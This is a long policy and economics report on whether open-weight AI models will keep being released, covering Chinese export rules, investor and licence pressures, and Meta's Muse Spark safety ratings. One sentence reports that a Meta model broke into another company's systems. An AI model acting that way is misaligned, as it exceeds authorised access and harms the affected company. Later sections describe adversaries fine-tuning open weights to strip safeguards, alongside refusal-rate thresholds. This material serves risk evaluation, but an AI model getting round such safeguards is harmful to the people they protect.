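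Moonshot's release timetable barely changed after the new rules appeared. It launched K3.1 Pro a week later and published the weights 12 days after that, compared with 11 days for Kimi K3. Zhipu's newest model is also public, despite its strength at cyberattacks. So there is no sign of a general slowdown after Kimi K3. But if officials had told a company to withhold a stronger model, outsiders might not have found out.

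### Misuse or national advantage

The ministry gives misuse as its first reason for controlling AI technology. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code tools to attack critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the plan more as an attempt to limit the transfer of technology that matters in China's competition with the United States.

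National advantage explains more of the plan. The same announcement covers 12 solar technologies, including large polysilicon production lines, which would not help a hacker. The ministry justifies including them by citing solar power's uses in space and defence. It also promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. A model's place in the world's top ten measures its competitive value better than its danger. A regulator concerned with marginal risk might use a similar ranking, since an outdated model adds little harm, but it would have no reason to list solar technologies.

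The treatment of open release fits the misuse argument especially badly. A Chinese company would need an export licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, though the licence might be automatic if the company ran the model on its own cloud abroad. But it would get an automatic licence if it published the same weights for anyone to download. Yuyuan Tantian presents openness as good for safety, because testing a model costs far less than training one and published weights let more researchers do the testing.

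Misuse is therefore a secondary reason to hold models back for now, though a serious attack on Chinese networks using a Chinese open model could quickly make it the main one. A government that aimed only to protect its technological lead would also stop companies from giving their best models away. Beijing allows open release because it brings customers, influence and outside help while China is still behind. Those benefits will shrink if Chinese models overtake American ones, and officials would then have a strong reason to hold the best models back even if nobody had misused them.

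## The case that investors will end open release

Some people expect investors to end open release before any government does. Each generation of models costs more to train than the last, and a company that gives its model away lets competitors sell it too. They think investors will eventually refuse to fund models that earn so little, and developers will have to keep their weights private or stop building models. This argument would apply even to models that pose no risk of misuse.

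Training costs have risen. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4–5 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 an estimated $60–100 million in 2023, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and leading models now cost hundreds of millions. Tech Policy Press, citing Mozilla, reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. If both figures describe the same market, closed models collect about twelve times as much for each unit of work as open ones.

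Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that research and development costs the same whether a company sells $100,000 or $100 million worth of AI, while the cost of running the model grows with sales. An inference provider that downloads an open model pays only the running cost, so it can make a profit at a price too low to repay the developer for training.

### An illustrative example

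The numbers in this example are invented. A closed leader earns $1,000 million a year from its model and spends $500 million on running it, which leaves a profit of $500 million before training costs. If it publishes the weights, competition cuts prices by 40%, so the same amount of use brings in only $600 million. Other hosts take 70% of that use, and their licence requires them to pay the developer 10% of their revenue. The developer then earns:

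- from its own service: 30% × $600 million − 30% × $500 million = $30 million
- from other hosts: 10% × (70% × $600 million) = $42 million

Its profit falls from $500 million to $72 million, so it should stay closed.

A challenger with a slightly weaker model might earn only $50 million if it stayed closed, because most customers would choose the leader. If opening the model so that anyone could host it brought it as much use as the leader's, the challenger would earn $72 million, a gain of $22 million.

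As the challenger catches up, it can earn more from a closed model. Once it could earn more than $72 million by keeping its model closed, releasing it openly would cost it money. That threshold is only about a seventh of the leader's profit, so on these numbers a laboratory would stop publishing its best model well before it caught up.

Whether the challenger gains by opening its model depends on the licence. If hosts paid nothing, it would earn only $30 million, less than it would by staying closed. It needs just under 5% of the hosts' revenue to make up the difference. But a share above about 17% would leave the hosts with a loss, because they make only $70 million before paying it.

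Training costs affect the decision to fund a model rather than the decision to open it once it is trained. If the challenger had spent $200 million on training, it would lose $128 million by opening and $150 million by staying closed. Opening would still be the better choice, but nobody would fund the next model unless they expected later profits or some other benefit.

### Evidence on who opens and why

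Developers have behaved roughly as the example suggests. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that the further a model was ahead of its rivals, the less likely its developer was to publish it. A lead ten points larger in quality was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Large technology companies were more likely than others to publish. The data end in early 2024, before Chinese developers began publishing models close to the frontier, but those developers are still challengers, so their releases are consistent with this pattern.

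The example counts only one year's profit, which may leave out the main reason developers release models openly. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness to developers covered less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the rest of the incentive to what a developer learns when others fine-tune and use its model, which helps it improve the next one and win more users later.

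That estimate is indirect. Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness so that their model matched developers' actual choices, then inferred how much long-term value would make those choices sensible. If some developers opened their models by mistake, or to please a government, the method would attribute those releases to expected future profit.

A company that catches up with its rivals may not always close its models. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), as keeping customers becomes more valuable to a company, it first becomes less open, so that customers' experience with its model doesn't help them switch to a rival. Once keeping them is valuable enough, the company becomes more open again and lowers its licence fee, because wider use early on helps it keep customers later.

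### Ball's argument about frontier investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is more concerned about investment in closed models. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development by discouraging investment in the frontier. Lambert agrees in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He expects closed laboratories to lose revenue and also to attract less investment, because investors will think the laboratories are worth less in the long run.

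Suppose the leader stays closed, with $1 billion in revenue and $500 million in running costs. If a rival's open model forces it to cut its prices by 40%, its revenue falls to $600 million even if it keeps every customer. Its running costs stay the same, so its profit drops from $500 million to $100 million. Customers were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

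Ball's employer would benefit if people accepted his argument, though Lambert says Ball personally supports open models. Lambert thinks the slowdown would be good for society, since it would leave more time to solve hard problems and spread power among more companies. He also doubts it would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, rejects the argument on law-and-economics grounds. If customers keep paying for the best models, he writes, the companies that make those models face little threat from free substitutes. If customers switch, they have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition. He thinks Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

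Ball's two claims are compatible if the lead is valuable but short. In the example, a company that keeps its lead for a full year earns $500 million. If an open rival forces the price cut after three months, the company earns $125 million in the first quarter and $25 million in each of the other three, or $200 million in total. A model that cost $300 million to train would then lose money over the year, even though customers paid the full price while the lead lasted.

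Stout argues more convincingly that profits can move elsewhere. Linux, which is free and does much of what Windows does, became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from the products around it. However, many companies share the cost of developing Linux, whereas one organisation usually has to pay for a large training run before anyone can use the model. Open models would therefore need backers with profitable products of their own.

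Ball also claims that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Krywko reports that Ball called this future "a dystopian hellscape". Stout replies that private companies already supply plenty of free software, so free AI doesn't have to come from the state. Ball would be right only if private backers withdrew and governments replaced them.

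Stout also considers whether free Chinese models amount to dumping, which means selling below cost to damage a foreign industry. A company that does this usually needs to recover its losses later, and he finds it hard to see how a laboratory that gives away its weights could do so. But the laboratory could keep its next model closed or charge companies that host the current one. Moonshot did the second with K3, which it published under a licence with such charges four days after his essay appeared.

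### What open developers earn

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts. The table takes Zhipu's figures from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's figures for the same period from *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026), a Chinese financial news report. Adjusted loss leaves out items such as payments in shares.

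| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Growth in research and development | 34% | 139% |
| Adjusted loss | about $292 million | $293 million |

Both companies spend more than twice their revenue on research, but their revenue is growing faster than that spending, which is the opposite of what the pessimists predict. Revenue is growing faster partly because it started small. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) points out that Zhipu's gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of earning it, rose by about 160 million yuan while its research spending rose by about 540 million.

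Sales accelerated over the summer. By August, Zhipu's sales were running at $1.6 billion a year and MiniMax's at $800 million, the latter according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of about 25% in the first half of the year. At that margin, $1.6 billion in sales would yield about $390 million in gross profit a year, but Zhipu's research spending at the first-half rate was about $630 million a year. Zhipu would need about $2.6 billion in annual sales to cover its research, if that spending stopped growing.

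Zhipu earned 86.5% of its revenue by selling access to its models through its API and online platform, up from 15% a year earlier, as its older business of installing models on customers' machines shrank. Its average API price has roughly doubled since the start of the year, while the cost of producing each token has fallen by about 80% (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*). Publishing weights has therefore not prevented Zhipu from raising prices, at least while demand exceeds the supply of computing power.

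Investors have so far been willing to cover the losses. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.2 in January, and the price briefly reached HK$2,980 in June. It had fallen by about 60% by the end of August, but at HK$1,195 it was still ten times the January price. In July the company sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion, or $4 billion, enough to pay for six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year.

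Moonshot and DeepSeek haven't published accounts, so these figures come from press reports. Moonshot's annualized revenue was $300 million in June, and a July funding round valued it at more than $30 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. That valuation was about a hundred times its annual revenue. By September, Moonshot's valuation had reached $50 billion and DeepSeek's was about $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot had also filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, and reports of how much it aimed to raise ranged from $3 billion to $5 billion.

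Western open developers have raised money too. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Reflection raised $2 billion the next month in a round led by Nvidia, a year before it announced its first model. Meta pays for its models mainly with advertising revenue, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so outside shareholders can complain about its open releases or sell their shares, but they can't force it to stop.

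These figures suggest that investors are backing fast growth and expect profits later. That could change quickly if growth slowed. The easiest way for a developer to raise profits might then be to stop letting other companies host its models.

Catching up is also cheaper than leading. Lambert argues in Interconnects that this helps explain how Chinese laboratories came so close to OpenAI and Anthropic with far less capital. Moonshot says improvements in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. If catching up remains cheap, open developers can survive on much less revenue than closed leaders need. But they would lose some of that cost advantage if they took the lead, or if Ball were right and the leaders slowed down.

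### Moonshot's revenue-sharing licence

Moonshot has tried to earn money from K3 while keeping its weights open. Under K3's licence, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost all inference providers exceed it. Companies can still run K3 for their own purposes without paying.

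The previous Kimi licence, for K2, was much looser and only required large commercial users to display the model's name (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K3 licence lets Moonshot ask hosts for a share of their revenue, and according to China Money Network, it was discussing such deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in September. Lambert reports that other prominent open developers are adopting similar licences for the same reason.

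This is a mild restriction on who may host the model. Moonshot's need for income explains it better than concern about misuse does, since any host that agrees to terms with Moonshot can offer the model.

Closing the model entirely might have been worse for Moonshot. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Moonshot also lacked the computers to meet demand for K3, so it needed other companies to host the model. In the example, Moonshot was better off collecting 10% of another company's sales than turning those customers away.

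The licence makes K3 easier for the American government to restrict. A provider that downloads a free file can argue that it has done no business with the developer. Interconnected points out that a provider with a contract can't easily argue this, so both financial sanctions and the Commerce Department's power over technology transactions would apply more clearly. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, large American hosts could not pay for the agreement they need to offer K3 lawfully. They might have to drop the model even if a court decided that sanctions did not cover the weights.

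### How investors could cause a restriction

Investors have several other ways to limit open release, but most of them remain conjecture.

| Cause | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Need for income leads to a restrictive licence | Happened with Kimi K3 |
| Investors fund a developer only if it stays closed | Conjecture; no public example |
| Shareholders or lenders react to a misuse incident | Conjecture |
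| Insurers refuse to cover open release | Conjecture |
| Governments limit who may invest | Happened in China and the United States, without ending open release |
| Owners of closed laboratories lobby for limits | Alleged; they deny seeking a ban |

In return for funding, an investor could require a developer to keep its model weights private or demand a veto over their release. It could also pay in instalments that depend on revenue. Such contracts are usually private, so outsiders might see only that a developer had stopped publishing. The best evidence against a general shift is that Zhipu and MiniMax have kept publishing weights since their stock market listings. Investors also have a reason to tolerate openness while it helps a start-up grow.

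**Disclosure and liability.** A serious attack using an open model could frighten investors who had never worried about misuse. If criminals used a listed company's model to shut down a hospital network, the company's share price might fall, and shareholders might sue, alleging that it had concealed test results showing the danger. The threat of such lawsuits would be stronger in the United States than in Hong Kong, which has no American-style class actions but does require listed companies to disclose price-sensitive information promptly.

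The hospitals could also sue the developer. An open licence can limit claims by people who accept it, but the victims of an attack never accepted it. They would still have to show that the developer was legally responsible for a stranger's actions, which could be difficult. Even so, the risk of a lawsuit might persuade lenders to favour closed developers, which can at least cut off an attacker's account.

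Liability also affects demand for open models. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) notes that closed providers may offer customers contractual assurances that open alternatives can't. A cautious business may therefore pay more for a closed model so that it has somebody to hold responsible. Inference providers could offer similar assurances for an open model they host, but they would take on the risks of a model they did not train.

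An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that publishes the weights of models above some level of capability, or charge it so much that keeping the weights private would be cheaper. Investors and large customers often insist on insurance, so a refusal could matter even where no law requires cover. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have little experience of claims over open models. A developer backed by a rich parent company or a government could also go without insurance.

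Governments have already intervened in who may invest in AI companies. Moonshot originally had an overseas holding company, a common arrangement that makes it easier for foreign funds to invest in Chinese start-ups. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot had to unwind this structure after new Chinese regulation. The change gives Beijing more control over who owns the company, which fits its wider effort to keep AI technology in China.

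US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 forbid Americans to make certain private investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules exempt publicly traded shares, so a Hong Kong listing gives a Chinese developer access to American money that it might not have been able to raise privately. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this gap by arguing that the United States restricted China's chips but left its access to capital alone. Its evidence is that Goldman Sachs and Bank of America were reportedly helping to arrange Moonshot's listing.

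Washington could close this gap by extending the rules to listed shares. That would make it more expensive for Chinese developers to raise money, but Moonshot already has Chinese backers, including Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned China Mobile. A developer short of foreign capital would also need more income from customers, which could push it towards closing its models. The American rules apply equally to open and closed Chinese developers, and are meant to slow a rival's technology rather than prevent criminal misuse.

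The owners of a closed laboratory have a financial reason to lobby for limits on open rivals. In the example, an open competitor costs the leader $400 million a year, so the leader could spend heavily on lobbying and still profit. Habibi's theoretical work also suggests that leaders may gain from holding open rivals back. David Sacks warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

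A financial motive for banning open models does not prove that a laboratory is campaigning for a ban. OpenAI signed the July open letter, and Anthropic denies seeking a ban. Their complaints about distillation could still lead to measures against Chinese open developers without any general rule on openness. If a laboratory did lobby for a ban, it would probably cite misuse, because lost profits would persuade few legislators. The misuse argument could then appear in the law even though the laboratory had lobbied for financial reasons. The argument might still be correct, so legislators would have to judge it on the evidence.

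### Investors who gain from open models

Other companies make money when models are cheap, and some of them are much richer than the open developers. Nvidia is investing $26 billion in open-weight research, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day, which calls this "layer defense". A business has a limited budget for AI, and whatever a closed laboratory keeps as profit isn't spent on chips. If the model is free, more of the budget can go to running it on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia can therefore benefit from an open model that earns its developer nothing.

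Cloud companies have a similar interest because they rent out the computers that run the models. Alibaba used to sell its largest Qwen models only through its own cloud, but in July it announced that it would publish the weights of one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo or a rival open model on its servers. But open models can also reduce the value of American cloud companies' stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic.

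Governments may pay for open models to avoid depending on foreign companies, as Switzerland did with its national model. China benefits from open release, and China Mobile was among the investors that put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May. Such funders don't need the model itself to make a profit, and they can afford to support openness for longer than a venture capital fund that has to repay its own investors.

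Because of these backers, financial pressure alone is unlikely to end open release completely. But they have less reason to fund the open release of the best model. Nvidia can sell chips for running any popular model, and a government may be content with one that works well in its own language. A developer that reached the frontier could keep its best model closed and publish an older or smaller one, which would satisfy many of these backers while protecting most of its income.

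## The case that developers will stop releasing by their own choice

A developer can stop publishing weights at any time, without a law or an investor requiring it. Some people expect most developers to do so eventually, publishing while they are catching up and stopping once a model seems too valuable or too dangerous to give away. Meta appeared to follow this pattern in April 2026, when it launched a closed flagship after three years of open ones, but it published the weights of a successor six months later.

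### What a developer weighs

Competitive position matters most to many companies, since publishing weights usually helps a challenger more than a leader.

Developers may also withhold weights to make their work harder to copy. Published weights reveal a model's size and design, which an API largely hides. Rivals can also distil an open model on their own machines, where the developer can't detect them or close their accounts. A company that has found a cheaper way to build models therefore has more to lose by publishing than one that uses well-known methods.

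Safety thresholds can rule out an open release but allow a closed one, because the developer can monitor customers of a closed model. Many companies have adopted frontier safety policies, which commit them to extra safeguards if a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Nearly all the published policies cover weapons and cyberattacks, according to James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

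A developer must also consider its legal exposure, because it can't correct every copy of an open model after a court or regulator objects. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Programmers admire companies that share their models, but a serious attack using one would embarrass its maker. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who regretted Meta's closed release, thought competition, safety and regulation all pushed developers towards caution. Competition can also push them to release models openly, as it may later have done at Meta.

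### Meta's open years

In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama weights only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. In July it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It kept publishing new Llama models until Llama 4 in April 2025.

Mark Zuckerberg gave a business reason for this policy in a 2024 essay. He argued that Meta makes its money from services and needed to be sure that no competitor could control the technology those services depend on, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Openness also gave Meta influence over how others built AI, although rivals with closed models earned more, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

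Much of that influence was abroad. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) examined 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. At least 23 built on an existing open model, and together they named 36 base models. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, including the bases of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Taiwan's TAIDE.

Meta's commitment to open weights weakened in 2025. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. A month later Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan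 (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

### Muse Spark and its safety rating

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, and kept the weights private. The model powered the Meta AI assistant, and Meta let a few partners try it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

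Wang gave a safety reason for the decision. After internal reviews of Muse Spark's biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks, he said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" (quoted in Chavez).

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, says that without safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model "high risk" in that area. It rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower". Meta then lowered the chemical and biological rating to "moderate or lower" by making the model refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent malicious users and monitoring suspicious behaviour over time. None of these safeguards would have worked reliably on downloaded copies.

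The high rating was therefore a credible reason to keep Muse Spark closed. But the same report contains evidence that at least one open model already had similar abilities. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on bottlenecks, the steps most likely to stop someone from making or using a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best open model. On biological threats the open model led 56.3 to 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Publishing Muse Spark might have added less danger than its rating suggests.

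### The August change of course

In July Meta (2026) reported that a new version, Muse Spark 1.1, had also reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards. But on 10 August Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume some open releases. The company published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that was distilled from Muse Spark and can run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time.

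Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta planned to open version 1.2 within weeks. Meta also promised to let an independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. Meta did not abandon the release after one of its models broke into another company's systems. It made the announcement days after news of the break-in, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

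Meta took nine weeks to publish the promised weights. In the meantime it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and then the Muse Wonder models, both closed. Lambert judged that Muse Wonder trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and was similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, was Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

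According to the model card that Lambert quotes, this training made the model more robust against misuse when it runs "without system guardrails". Meta still recommended that anyone deploying it add their own guardrails. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning the model. Meta had made the model harder to misuse as downloaded but had also given people convenient tools to retrain it. Meta also advertised that Muse Spark Open could run on a high-end Apple desktop, despite its 816 billion parameters.

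### Meta's reasons and outsiders' explanations

Zuckerberg said in August that he worried more about the centralisation of AI than about the specific risks others discussed. He called open-source models a "positive and important force" against centralisation, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He also opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to beat them. Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

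Outsiders have suggested more commercial motives. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to reassure investors and to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness would also set Meta apart from its closed rivals and give it a political argument. These are inferences from Meta's position, since no published internal documents show how it decided.

A commercial motive fits both Meta's decision to release Muse Spark 1.2 openly and its decision to keep the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so Meta openly released a model that open rivals had already surpassed and kept one that could compete with the best closed models. Zuckerberg's concern about centralisation explains only the open release. Safety explains why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, but it is harder to reconcile with opening Muse Spark 1.2 so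 soon after Meta rated its two predecessors "high risk".

Even so, competition may not have caused the August reversal. Meta had said in April that it hoped to open later versions, so it may have just followed through. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 less than four weeks before Zuckerberg's announcement could still have affected the timing.

### The terms of Muse Spark Open

The licence for Muse Spark Open allows internal research and applications but sets several conditions on products. A company needs a separate agreement if revenue from its entire business exceeds $20 million a month. Kimi K3's revenue limit is a twelfth as high but applies only to companies that sell access to the model.

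Llama and Kimi licences have required labels similar to "Built with Muse", and Lambert reports that almost nobody complies. The acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, is the only one of these conditions that mainly concerns misuse.

The conditions extend to the model's outputs, so Lambert thinks it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on Muse's answers. The restriction is in tension with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026).

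Meta's use policy has a better legal basis than some others because it is part of the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to a use policy. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, whose broad permissions probably override any separate list of forbidden uses.

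Even a policy inside the licence may be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright, the usual basis of an open licence, may not protect weights, because copyright requires a human author. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that users can reach only through a link and may never have noticed. Meta could probably enforce its policy against a company that openly broke it, but it would have to discover a private user's breach before it could act.

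### Which flagships are open

Meta combines four partial restrictions: it published Muse Spark 1.2 after a newer version was out, gave it extra safety training that slightly lowered its scores, put it under a restrictive licence, and offered a much smaller model on easier terms. Other developers use one or two of these restrictions, or publish nothing.

| Developer | Leading recent model | Are its weights public? | Other open models |
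|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 family | No | gpt-oss (2025) |
| Google | Gemini 4 | No | Gemma family |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | No | None |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | No | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Not by 17 October 2026 | Earlier Mistral models |
| Alibaba | Qwen with 2.4 trillion parameters | Promised in July 2026 | Smaller Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, 12 days after launch | Kimi K3 |
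| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Yes, after a staged release | Earlier GLM models |

The American companies in the table keep their best models closed, while Moonshot and Zhipu publish theirs after a delay. Nationality may matter less than how a company's models compare with its rivals', since the closed companies also have the strongest models. Mistral trails the leaders, but it still announced its flagship model's scores before publishing the weights.

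### How Meta's framework treats open release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classifies a model as "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether a model is safe to release.

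Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases but tests them differently, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). For an ordinary closed model, Meta considers attackers who use clever prompts to try to get around its refusals. For an open model, it also considers attackers who retrain the weights, so its testers train the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become.

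A model could therefore pass Meta's tests for a closed service but fail them for an open release. In the first cyber test, Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high risk" and won't release it in that form until it has been tested on harder, more realistic challenges. A model that scored 70% before retraining and 80% afterwards would need the harder tests only if Meta planned to publish its weights.

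For chemical and biological risks, the framework's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when attackers try to defeat its safeguards. A closed developer can catch some of the remaining requests with filters and monitoring, but an open developer has to rely on the model's refusals.

If applied strictly, these rules would make it hard for Meta to release the weights of a model like the original Muse Spark. Meta would need evidence that, after hostile retraining, the model's dangerous abilities would stay below the threshold or its refusals would still hold. The model card for Muse Spark Open makes the weaker claim that extra training made the model more robust.

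Stronger Chinese models would not obviously justify a lower risk rating either. Meta defines a catastrophe as an outcome that people could not achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a model can be "high risk" even if an equally dangerous one is already available to download. However, Meta does compare its models with similar ones, and its framework lets it weigh other factors in its final decision.

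### What two proposals would have developers do

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Zhipu published a framework specifically for open models in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend these steps before publication:

1. Filter hazardous material out of the training data, and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
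2. Attack a copy as a capable adversary would, by fine-tuning it and editing its weights. Give auditors full access to the model.
3. Compare the results with what existing models and other tools already make possible.
4. Set stricter limits than for a closed model, taking into account who might use the model, where they might use it and how well society could withstand the harm.
5. Publish the weights if the model is in the green zone, where even altered copies pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, release it in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, suspend the release.

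How much scrutiny a model gets depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind could get a simpler evaluation. This spares small developers a heavy burden. However, a specialised model could be dangerous without being near the frontier overall.

Developers would still have a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, and they acknowledge that people with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company eager to release a model could place it in the green zone when a more cautious company would place it in yellow.

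Under the threat-actor taxonomy Zhang published in August 2026, a developer would specify the attacker it has in mind before running any test, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. These matter because a team of specialists with a laboratory and a year to work might complete a dangerous task that biology students failed to complete in an afternoon. Zhang compares his approach to medical trials, in which researchers record their plans in advance. Specifying the attacker first would make it harder for a developer to test against a weak one and then present the result as if it applied to all attackers.

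A developer of open-weight models can't safely plan only for unskilled attackers because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered copy for anyone to use. Zhang's taxonomy would make a developer's assumptions about attackers explicit. But he leaves the acceptable level of risk and the rules for staged release to later work, so a developer could describe its attackers perfectly and still not know whether to release the model.

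### Whether misuse findings have stopped a release

Concern about misuse has delayed open releases and changed what developers publish. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared malicious uses, such as generating fake news. It published that version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, then released it the next month.

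Zhipu and Moonshot both took precautions against misuse, but neither permanently withheld its model. Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks, meaning abilities that help both defenders and attackers. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and Zhipu published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and published the model on schedule.

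The original Muse Spark is the closest to a counterexample. Meta reported a high chemical and biological risk, and Wang called the model unsuitable for open release. But Meta also had commercial reasons to keep it closed, and the company published a later version within six months. Stronger evidence would include test results for the proposed open version and a decision against the developer's commercial interests.

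Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang notes. This shows that a finding about misuse can stop a general release, but it isn't an example of a cancelled open release, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its main models anyway. Other developers may have cancelled open releases over such findings without disclosing it, since they don't have to announce these decisions.

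### When developers return to openness

Several developers have become more open when they had something to gain from it. Moonshot's closed Kimi chatbot was one of China's most popular in 2024, but it lost users to competitors such as DeepSeek, and Moonshot then turned to open weights in 2025. OpenAI published no open-weight language model for six years after GPT-2. After DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months after R1.

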